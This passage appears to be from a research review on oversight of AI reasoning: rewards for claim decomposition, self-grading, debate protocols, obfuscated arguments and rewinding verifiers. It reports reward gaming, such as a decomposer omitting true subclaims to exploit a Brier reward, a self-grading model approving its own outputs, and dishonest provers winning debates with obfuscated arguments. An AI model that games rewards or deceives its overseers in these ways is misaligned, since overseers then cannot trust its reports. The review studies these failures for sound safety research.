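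| Judge's verdict with all the answers | Verdict without this answer | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | +½ (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

The whole set of questions receives the score of its lowest-scoring question, so several good questions cannot offset a harmful one. Roy Dipta and colleagues had first asked the judge to rate how relevant each question was, but it rated almost every question at about 0.9.

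Taking the lowest score can leave padding unpenalised, as in the case for option A. "Did Mara accept the offer?" is necessary, because without its answer the judge might accept the claim. "Did another employer offer her better pay?" is redundant, because the judge would reject the claim even without its answer. The set therefore scores ½. Adding "Did Mara work at the harbour?" leaves the score at ½, so the rewards for question count and low overlap have to discourage this padding.

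The joint reward scores each question on three criteria: whether the document can answer it, whether it asks about a single thing, and whether the model's answer is faithful to the document. It multiplies the three scores and averages the products over the questions. A question with a made-up answer scores zero, however well the model phrased the question. If the model answers "I don't know", the reward omits the third score, so the model does not lose the reward for giving that answer.

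Roy Dipta and colleagues reduced about 155,000 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets to 5,464 by removing near-duplicates and keeping mainly claims for which an existing fact-checker's verdict was uncertain. The table gives balanced accuracy on nine test sets from the same sources as the training data or similar ones, and on two that were less similar to the training data.

| System | Nine similar test sets | Two less similar test sets |
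|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, verdict only | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Best of eight other decomposition methods, 7B | 81.9% | 67.0% |
| DecomposeRL, 7B | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| DecomposeRL, labels for only 10% of claims | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Best decomposition method, 32B | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asking itself questions | 86.8% | 73.8% |

On the nine similar sets, the other eight decomposition methods all did worse than asking the 7B model directly for a verdict. Training made decomposition worthwhile on those sets, but on the two less similar sets, trained decomposition beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by only 1.3 points.

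When Roy Dipta and colleagues removed either the coverage or the necessity reward, accuracy on the similar sets fell by 0.1 points, so much of the gain there may come from rewarding the verdict. On the less similar sets, accuracy fell by 3.9 points without the coverage reward and by 4.8 without the necessity reward. These rewards seem to help the skill transfer to new material, although two test sets are weak evidence.

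The version with few labels also gives a way to train on unlabeled claims. GRPO already samples several outputs per claim, and the most common verdict among them replaces the missing label in the coverage reward. A question counts as necessary if removing its answer changes the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

### Fitting the subclaims to a fixed verifier

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposer to suit one verifier. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 decompositions generated by a 405-billion-parameter model. They then used GRPO to train it on 2,300 sentences and short passages with truth labels, taken from the ChatGPT and PerplexityAI data that Lu and colleagues used.

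The reward is the sum of three equally weighted parts. The first is for correct format. The second comes from a 70-billion-parameter model that grades each subclaim against a checklist, with criteria such as being checkable and adding nothing to the original. The third comes from a fixed 7-billion-parameter verifier that uses evidence from Wikipedia to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true.

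Magomere and colleagues compared two ways of turning these probabilities into a reward. The all-or-nothing version accepts the claim if every subclaim's probability passes a threshold and rejects it otherwise, then gives 1 if that decision matches the claim's label and 0 if it does not. The Brier version takes the geometric mean m of the n probabilities (the nth root of their product) and gives 1 − (m − ℓ)², where ℓ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

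Suppose the verifier gives A1 a probability of 0.95 and A2 a probability of 0.10. The geometric mean is 0.31 and the label is 0, so the reward is about 0.90. If the decomposer drops A1 and writes only A2, the mean falls to 0.10 and the reward rises to 0.99. A model that states a probability gets the best expected Brier score by stating it honestly, but the decomposer only chooses what the verifier sees, so it can gain by leaving out true parts of a false claim.

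The results are consistent with this worry. The table gives macro-F1 and the average number of subclaims on PerplexityAI sentences, which resemble the training data, and on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers on general knowledge.

| Training of the decomposer | PerplexityAI: F1 | Subclaims | FELM: F1 | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 67.46 | 2.00 | 68.57 | 5.05 |
| Format and all-or-nothing verifier reward | 70.86 | 1.95 | 58.94 | 3.78 |
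| Format and Brier verifier reward | 72.71 | 1.49 | 64.94 | 3.40 |
| Larger model's examples only | 71.55 | 2.28 | 66.39 | 5.01 |
| Examples, then all three rewards (Brier) | 73.15 | 2.36 | 67.23 | 5.22 |

The Brier reward beat the all-or-nothing reward on both sets. But when trained with either reward and no checklist, the decomposer wrote fewer subclaims and did worse on FELM than it did untrained. The examples and the checklist corrected most of this, though the full method still scored below the untrained model on FELM.

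Across six test settings, the full method averaged 71.75, compared with 69.17 for the same model without training and 65.91 for the splitting system by Lu and colleagues. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model with the same prompt reached 71.30, so the main benefit is that a much smaller model can perform about as well. On FELM and another set of long answers, balanced accuracy was only about 56%, where chance is 50%.

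What the decomposer learned partly carried over to a fact-checking model it had not trained with. With that model as the verifier, the trained decomposer's subclaims gave higher balanced accuracy than the untrained decomposer's in four of the six settings.

### Rewarding the answering model for true claims

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded a model for both its answer and the claims behind it. They call the method verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess puzzles. The model first learned from 10,000 examples to write its analysis in a fixed form. For each of up to three candidate moves, it writes what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program can extract each statement and compare it with the rules or a chess engine.

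The reward is

R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K).

R_form rewards the correct format, and R_acc rewards the quality of the chosen move. Each r scores one kind of claim from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. λ sets how much the claims count relative to the move.

The weights shift during training towards the kinds of claim the model gets wrong. Each kind's weight is proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), where μ is the model's recent average score on that kind, with a minimum so that no kind drops out. A lower T makes the weights differ more. With T = 0.5 and average scores of 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on win rates, captures would get a weight of 0.27 and win rates 0.73.

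Kim and colleagues compared this with GRPO that started from the same examples but rewarded only format and the chosen move. In the table, consistency is the share of puzzles on which the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
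| Qwen3 8B, move rewarded | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, move and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, examples only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, move rewarded | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, move and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding the claims hardly changed how often the models found the best move, but it kept their written analysis from deteriorating. When training rewarded only the move, the second model contradicted its own analysis on more than two thirds of the puzzles.

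The same happened on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Rewarding only the final answer gave 76.0% correct answers but just 65.8% correct arithmetic steps. Rewarding the steps as well gave 76.3% correct answers and 90.5% correct steps.

Lucky guesses explain little of the decline in reasoning in chess. The puzzles have 27 legal moves on average, so a random move would be the best one only about 4% of the time. The reasoning got worse because the reward did not depend on it. Training on four-option questions would have this problem as well as the problem of lucky guesses.

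Accurate written claims help a supervisor even when the answers don't improve, because she relies on the claims to accept or reject an answer. But exact rules or an engine checked every claim in these experiments. A program could check B1 against a sentence in the story, but there is no rule for checking whether anything else explains why Mara quit.

### Checking one subclaim instead of all of them

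Labelling every subclaim in every sampled output takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one likely error in an output, and an outside validator checks only that error. If the validator confirms it, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the output receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Later sections describe how a debate can supply a reward in a similar way.

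Under the AND rule, an answer passes exactly when its weakest subclaim passes, so one check can replace checking every subclaim, but only if the critic finds the weakest one. In the earlier example, one of five subclaims is false, and the verifier passes 95% of true subclaims and 20% of false ones. Checking all five accepts the wrong answer 16% of the time. Checking only one accepts it 50% of the time if the critic picks the false subclaim 60% of the time, and 80% of the time if the subclaim is picked at random. However, a fully true answer passes a single check 95% of the time, compared with 77% when all five subclaims are checked.

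Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies and measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. For eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share was 65.3% before training. Training that checked every fact raised it to 86.7% with about 439,000 checks, while training with the critic raised it to 88.9% with about 77,000. In the first rounds of training with the critic, before the critic had learned to find real errors, the share fell slightly to 64.1%.

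They also ran two tests on the 4-billion-parameter model to see which parts mattered. When the validator returned random verdicts, training made the model slightly worse (60.7%, down from 61.9%). When the critic stayed fixed, the share of supported facts was 82.5%, higher than the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the model reached that share by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. A model can earn a reward that only penalizes errors by saying little, which for an answering model would mean writing vague subclaims that are hard to fault.

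### Labels from consistency among claims

A developer can also look for labels that fit together, without asking anyone which claims are true. Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization does this with a pretrained model. On TruthfulQA, it labels each answer option as correct or incorrect, the per-option format described earlier.

The method gives a whole set of labels the score

U = αP − I.

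P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when given all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow one concept that the model recognises. I is the number of contradictions among the labels, and α balances the two terms. I is needed because P alone would favour giving every option the same label. On TruthfulQA, labelling two different answers to the same question as true counts as a contradiction.

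Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels (eight works well) and adds or revises one at a time. If a new label contradicts an old one, the method tries the consistent combinations and keeps the best. It accepts changes that raise U, and occasionally accepts one that lowers U so that the search does not get stuck early. The developer then trains the model on the labels the search found.

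With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method was about as accurate on TruthfulQA as training on the true labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was moderately worse. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that rule.

Consistency can therefore only bring out what a model already represents. A model with a connected set of misconceptions could still label them consistently. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that methods that optimize for consistency succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data.

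Subclaims would allow more checks of this kind. For example, if Mara declined the offer, she cannot have quit for better pay. Wen and colleagues did not use such links between claims on TruthfulQA. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay on OpenAI's alignment plans, lists task decomposition and logical consistency among many checks that a developer could apply together. It argues that a model passing all of them would be either truthful or a remarkably consistent liar, and that each added check makes lying harder.

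The rule that only one answer can be true is safe to use only with the root-claim wording. In the merged wording, B and the extra option E ("something in the foreman's desk") are both true, so the rule would wrongly label one of them false.

### When a model grades itself

Letting a model judge its own subclaims would remove the need for a separate verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instruction following. Before training, a language model turns each instruction into a checklist of questions, such as "Does the response have three bullet points?". A verifier judges each item, and the reward is the share of items that pass. Partial credit helps early in training, when few responses pass every item, but as with any rule that rewards the fraction passed, a response can score 0.8 while failing the most important item.

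With separate verifiers, the method worked well. The test, IFEval, has 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check exactly.

| Reward during training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% |
| 20-billion-parameter verifier, checklist | 84.2% |
| 20-billion-parameter verifier, one verdict on the whole response | 80.8% |
| 120-billion-parameter verifier, checklist | 85.0% |
| 120-billion-parameter verifier, one verdict on the whole response | 85.6% |
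| Exact rule-based checks | 88.9% |

Dash and colleagues report that the checklist helped the smaller verifier by 3.4 points but did not help the larger one. The quality of the checklist also mattered. In shorter runs with the smaller verifier, the model reached 75.1% with its own checklists, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9% with the true list of requirements.

Dash and colleagues then had the model grade its own responses while training updated both how it responded and how it graded. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Such a model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of what it already writes, and the reward does not distinguish the two. In the Mara example, a model that argued for better pay could increase its reward just by accepting A2. If it comes to accept everything, every output gets the maximum reward and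 training stalls.

They countered this by training the model's grading on examples with known labels and on clear cases from its own recent outputs, taking several votes on each item, and penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole. The best combination of these fixes reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The run that collapsed lasted 400 steps, so this result does not show that the fixes would hold over longer training.

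Freezing the grader prevents the drift, but when a frozen copy of the starting model did the grading, the trained model scored 73.8%, the same as before training. The gain in the self-grading runs therefore probably depended on the labelled examples, which all came from outside the model.

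## When an opponent decides which subclaim is examined

Checking every leaf claim soon becomes impractical as a tree of subclaims grows. If each claim splits into b subclaims and the tree is d levels deep, it has b^d leaves. With b = 4 and d = 5, a model must write 341 decompositions and a judge must check 1,024 leaves. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that in harder cases, an argument made entirely of steps a person can judge may be too long even for the model to write out.

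Following a single path from the root to one leaf takes far less work. The model writes d decompositions containing b × d subclaims, and the judge checks one leaf. In the example, the model writes five decompositions containing 20 subclaims. Doubling the depth to ten raises the number of leaves to over a million, but the model writes only 40 subclaims along a path.

Checking a single path is useful only if someone picks the right one. Suppose the root claim needs all 1,024 leaves to be true and exactly one is false. A random path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, while someone who can always tell which branch contains the error reaches it every time.

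### Recursive debate

Recursive debate lets a second model, the opponent, choose which subclaim is examined and rewards it for finding an error. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the basic recursive form. A *prover*, the untrusted model that proposes and defends an answer, breaks its claim into subclaims and asserts that each is true. The opponent picks a subclaim it thinks is false, and the prover breaks that one down in turn. This repeats until they reach a leaf, which the judge checks. The prover wins if the leaf is true; otherwise the opponent wins.

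Suppose the prover argues that Mara quit for better pay, using A1 ("Another employer offered Mara better pay") and A2 ("Mara accepted the offer"). The opponent picks A2. The prover splits it into "The yard made Mara an offer" and "Mara said yes to it", and the opponent picks the second. The judge then needs to read only the sentence that says she turned the offer down.

Under the AND rule, a false leaf defeats the argument at every level above it, even if every other subclaim is true. The answer may still be right, because a model can defend a right answer with a false subclaim. For example, if the case for option B included the false statement that Mara quit on the evening she found the report, B would still be correct, but the prover would lose the debate. This gives an honest prover a reason to avoid careless subclaims.

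A true leaf proves much less, since the other 1,023 leaves remain unchecked. How much it proves depends on how well the opponent chose. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, each wrong answer has one false leaf, and the judge never makes a mistake. If the opponent picks the right branch 90% of the time at each of the five levels, it reaches the false leaf in 59% of debates about wrong answers. An answer that survives the debate then has a 71% chance of being right. If the opponent picks at random, that chance stays at about 50%.

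### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An *obfuscated argument* is a decomposition with an error that none of the participants can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this problem and thought it might limit both debate and amplification.

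Beth Barnes's example uses a number x that is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that x is not prime without finding its factors. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find those factors in reasonable time when x is large enough.

A dishonest prover claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of x. The opponent picks an interval, the prover divides it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge checks by division.

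As a small example, let x be 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the prover only has to cover 2 to 92. It claims that x has no factor in 2–31, none in 32–61 and none in 62–92. The last claim is false because 89 is a factor, which the opponent can easily discover by trying each number in that range.

If x has 600 digits, there are about 10³⁰⁰ candidates. With ten intervals per round, the debate takes only about 300 rounds, but the opponent has to guess the right interval every time, so its chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Both models can run the quick test, which shows that some step in the argument is wrong, but neither can find that step. The prover wins almost every debate, so training rewards it for a false claim.

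The judge cannot solve this by accepting the opponent's claim that there is an error somewhere, because the opponent could claim the same about a long argument that is correct. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer may be able to say where they are.

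One way to avoid this problem is to give up recursion. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the prover writes out the full argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, but the debaters lose the saving from writing only one path.

### How prover-estimator debate works

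The 2025 protocol still follows a single path, but the opponent no longer has to locate the error. This opponent is an *estimator*, a model that only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to examine next.

1. The prover states whether the root claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. A program makes a random draw with that probability. If the estimate is 0.3, the draw comes out "true" 30% of the time. The prover gets a small starting reward if the draw matches its statement.
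3. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in order. The program draws "true" or "false" for each one before moving on, and the estimator can take the earlier draws into account.
5. The program combines the draws with an agreed rule, such as AND or a majority vote. The result is a true-or-false verdict on the current claim, which the program compares with the estimate from step 3 to calculate the prover's reward.
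6. The prover chooses a subclaim where it thinks the estimate is wrong. This becomes the current claim, and the process returns to step 3.
7. At a leaf, the judge's verdict replaces the random draws. The prover has to supply the evidence for the leaf without seeing the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to fit the evidence to its earlier statements.

The prover's reward in each round is

w × g × (v − p),

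where p is the estimate in dispute and v is the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover's prediction g is +1 if it said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The estimator gets the same amount with the opposite sign. So an error costs the estimator something on average only if the prover can predict its direction, unlike with the Brier score, which penalises every error.

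The weight w is smallest for the starting reward and grows as the debate approaches the leaf. The final check has weight 1, the round before it has weight r, the one before that r², and so on, where r is at most ¼.

### A round with numbers

Suppose an honest prover defends option B with subclaims B1, B2 and B3 under the AND rule. The judge can check B3 directly, and r is 0.05. The estimator wrongly gives the root claim a probability of 0.30, and the prover says this is too low. The estimator then gives B1 a probability of 0.9, B2 a probability of 0.8 if B1 is true, and B3 a probability of 0.5 if both are true. All three subclaims are drawn true with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The prover chooses B3 for the final check and says that 0.5 is too low. The table gives the prover's average rewards when B1 and B2 are drawn true before that check.

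| Stage | Estimate in dispute | Compared with | Weight | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 for the root claim | The prover's statement that it is true | 0.0025 | 0.00075 |
| Subclaims | 0.30 for the root claim | 0.36 from the draws | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Final check | 0.50 for B3 | The judge's verdict, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

(The first two rows average over all draws. In a single debate, the reward in the middle row is either 0.035 or −0.015, depending on whether all three draws come out true.)

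If the estimator had given every true claim a probability of 1, the prover would have received only the starting reward of 0.0025. If the estimator had instead understated the root claim's probability but estimated the subclaims honestly, the verdict from the draws would have been 1, and the prover would have gained 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 in that round. The growing weights therefore penalize the estimator for starting with a false estimate, whether it corrects the estimate later or leaves that to the judge.

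Suppose, by contrast, that the prover makes an obfuscated argument by breaking a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover picks one and labels its estimate too low. At the final check, the prover gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it labels the estimate too high. In ordinary recursive debate, the prover would have won nine times out of ten.

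The estimates for the subclaims must also fit the estimate for their parent. If the estimator treated the ten subclaims as independent, all ten draws would come out true 35% of the time, even though it gives the parent claim a probability of 0. It can avoid this by basing each subclaim's probability on the earlier draws. If the first nine come out true, it gives the tenth a probability of 0, and once one comes out false, it gives the rest a probability of 1.

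### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and one against dishonest provers. In both, n is the question's length in bits, and ε is a small error in the estimator's probabilities.

- **An honest prover can do well.** If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim in its decomposition, and the decomposition is stable, it can secure an average payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n. This holds on almost all questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computing it has.
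- **A dishonest prover does worse.** For any given prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to about A/n, where A is the share of questions it answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing than the prover, but not exponentially more as questions get longer. This guarantee holds even if the argument is unstable or neither model can answer the subclaims.

A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly would therefore earn at most about 0.6/n, while one that is always honest could earn almost 1/n. The paper also considers a prover that commits to a strategy before the estimator chooses its best response. If suitable decompositions exist, such a prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly when it maximises its payoff, which means more than 96% for ε = 0.01.

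These are averages over many questions, so a supervisor cannot tell from the result of one debate whether that answer is right. A developer can compare the prover's average payoff with the guaranteed level to see whether training has worked.

The amount of computation the estimator needs is a serious practical limit. It grows with 2^(2b), where b is the number of subclaims per round, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a million. With ε = 0.01, the theorem's formula gives a b in at least the hundreds, which makes the bound on computation far too large to be feasible. The computation is manageable in theory only because b does not grow with the length of the question.

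The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Guan and Hou separately tested, in controlled experiments, whether ordinary training leads models to such strategies.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution about training. It finds that competing debaters can teach a learner less well than cooperating ones, and that a little noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

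### Why the argument must be stable

A decomposition is stable if small errors in the subclaim probabilities cause an even smaller error in the parent's probability. In the theorem, if every subclaim estimate is within ε of the truth, the parent's probability must be within ε/2, so when ε = 0.1 the parent can be off by at most 0.05. The table shows the case where all the subclaims are true but the estimator gives each one a probability of 0.9.

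| Rule for combining subclaims | Parent's probability | Error in the parent | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must be true | 0.73 | 0.27 | No |
| All ten must be true | 0.35 | 0.65 | No |
| At least two of three must be true | 0.97 | 0.03 | Yes |

Without stability, a dishonest estimator can deny a true claim by spreading its error across the subclaims. In the ten-subclaim case, it can make the parent claim look probably false while being off by at most 0.1 on each subclaim. The prover then gains little whichever subclaim it picks.

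The AND rule is unstable even with two subclaims, so the guarantee does not cover the decomposition of option B into B1, B2 and B3. It also does not cover an ordinary mathematical proof, because every step has to be correct. The guarantee would apply only if a prover supported its answer with several lines of evidence and still had a good case if one of them failed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to build such arguments when there is enough independent evidence for each judgement. The prover supplies several pieces of evidence, and the majority decides the judgement. If five independent pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. If all five come from the same source and fail together, the majority is right only 90% of the time. For example, five colleagues who say that Mara quit over the report are little better evidence than one if they all heard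 it from the same person.

The protocol cannot check whether evidence is independent. This affects safety as well as usefulness, because correlated evidence can lead the majority vote to a wrong answer that is then defended in the debate. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that a prover could supply evidence that looks independent but is not. Its author does not work on debate and says no specialist had checked the argument, but the paper itself leaves the problem open.

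### Barnes's objection and the reply

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on recursive decomposition. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

Irving replied that he agreed. According to the post, the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more studies with human participants and datasets designed to test for it.

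The researcher Jacob Pfau challenged Barnes's view, suggesting that the result should change many people's minds because it shows that obfuscation threatens only the honest prover's ability to win, not the ability to stop a dishonest one. Barnes answered that she had always seen it this way, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she posed in 2020 was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

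The prime-number example supports her view. Under the new protocol, a prover no longer benefits from claiming that a composite number has no factors in any interval. But if the number is prime, an honest prover can't rely on the same list of intervals, because that argument is unstable: it needs every interval claim to be true. The honest prover therefore needs a different kind of argument. The protocol still improves safety, since rejecting a good argument is usually less dangerous than rewarding a false one, but it does not make long chains of reasoning checkable.

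Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because short, stable arguments can support most of a model's knowledge. The other is a protocol that can identify cases where the debaters would know which branch contained an error if there was one. Mathematicians, for example, may quickly see that a proposed step in a long proof is false because they understand the concepts behind it, but no such understanding helps anyone find the factors of a large number.

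Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence that one proof is more natural than another.

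Other commenters raised problems that stability does not address. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the error is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two must have similar knowledge and ability, as copies of the same model would, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. Another pointed out that a prover could word its subclaims to exploit a consistent bias in the human judge. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if someone checked the whole tree.

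### A simpler debate with a matching limit

In 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, co-written by Brown-Cohen, replaced the probability estimates with random sampling. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent never needs to know which subclaim is false. It can win immediately by showing that the claim depends too heavily on a few subclaims. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the combining rule, and the debate continues until the judge checks a leaf.

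Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 statements are false. Checking one statement at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. An opponent can reject a case in which a single false statement could change the result. If the prover had named only 50 papers, for example, one false statement could be enough, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time.

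The paper measures this weakness with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If an argument has sensitivity ρ, the opponent samples a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the opponent reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table compares two trees with five levels.

| Rule at each level | Leaves in the tree | ρ | Chance of exposing a wrong answer in one debate |
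|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 subclaims must be true | 1,024 | 4 | At least 1 in 1,024 |
| Most of 99 must be true, and the prover claims 66 | 9.5 billion | About 4 | At least 1 in 1,024 |

In both cases, about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of exposing a wrong answer. That is far fewer checks than 9.5 billion leaves would require. But under the AND rule, it is about three times as many as checking the entire tree, so random debates are worse than checking every leaf.

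The new protocol improves on the 2025 guarantees in two ways. Each wrong answer has at least the stated chance of exposure, whereas the earlier result held only on average over many questions. Each debater's best strategy is also to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does, so the opponent no longer has to adapt to a particular prover. The authors expect this to make training more stable. An honest prover still has to solve its subclaims and find a decomposition with low sensitivity.

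The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. To find an error reliably in a tree with sensitivity ρ at every level, the opponent and judge together need to ask a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^d. This supports Barnes's doubts about long chains of reasoning. However, the limit includes the opponent's questions, so an opponent that already knows where the error is can still lead the judge to it.

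### Replacing the opponent with a reset

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth, which may not hold when a supervisor trusts neither. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026; not the Guan of Guan and Hou) drop this assumption and use a single prover. Their verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit them.

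In their method, the prover first commits to an answer for each human judgement that a computation needs. It then uses techniques from theoretical computer science to prove that these answers lead to the result it claims. The verifier checks a random sample of the answers against real human judgements.

Checking a random sample of judgements works only for a robust computation, one whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. If the result stays the same with up to 5% of them wrong, a prover that claims a wrong result must have falsified more than 5%. A random sample of 59 judgements then includes a false one at least 95% of the time, however large the computation is. The number of judgements the verifier needs to check is roughly inversely proportional to the share of errors the computation can tolerate.

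Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that used between 256 and 67 million judgements from a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier typically checked about 76 of them. Not counting a one-time preparation step, it was faster than the direct computation only above about seven million judgements. For the largest computation, it took about an eighth as long.

The method gives no protection if the prover can store notes somewhere the reset does not erase. The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation, which is hard to provide for a question about why Mara quit. The argument for option B is not robust, since one false subclaim out of three overturns it.

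## The first attempt to train the method on multiple-choice questions

The theorem behind prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. Guan and Hou, of Harvard University, tried to train both the prover and the estimator on QuALITY and published the result in June 2026. They describe their work as the first end-to-end implementation of the protocol. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had already reported training models to debate QuALITY questions under a different protocol, with one side defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

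Neither of Guan and Hou's models learned much. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not translate into something that models can learn through ordinary training. But one would also expect these results if the training signal was too weak and noisy to teach the models anything.

### The setup

Each debate concerns one candidate answer, which either comes from a base model or is one of the listed options.

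| Part | What Guan and Hou used |
|---|---|
| Prover and estimator | Separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and in later runs 3-billion and 8-billion ones |
| Oracle | GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, with several checks of each leaf and a majority vote |
| Debates | Three per question in each iteration |
| Estimator's training | Every iteration, to lower its Brier score against the oracle's labels |
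| Prover's training | Every fifth iteration, with GRPO and a penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| Length | Up to 100 iterations for the 1-billion model, so at most 20 prover updates |

The uneven schedule follows from the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who recommend several estimator updates for each prover update so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to it.

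### Departures from the protocol

Guan and Hou kept the division of roles but changed most of the rules that connect the roles to rewards.

| Original protocol | Guan and Hou's version |
|---|---|
| The prover says whether the root claim is true or false | The root claim always says that the candidate answer is correct |
| The prover predicts whether an estimate is too high or too low, and gains only if it is right | The paper describes no such prediction. The reward favours subclaims that the estimator misjudges and decompositions that lead to correct answers |
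| The estimator loses whatever the prover gains | The estimator pays a Brier penalty |
| The judge's verdict enters only at the leaf | The oracle's verdict supplies labels for claims higher up as well |
| An agreed rule combines the subclaims into a verdict on their parent | The paper describes no such rule |

With the changed root claim, an honest prover may have to decompose a claim that it knows is wrong. In the original protocol, if the candidate answer is that Mara quit for better pay, the prover can instead argue that this is false.

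Training the estimator on the Brier score is a reasonable simplification, since the score rewards honest probabilities. But this training needs a correct label for every subclaim scored, whereas the original protocol needs only the judge's verdict on the leaf.

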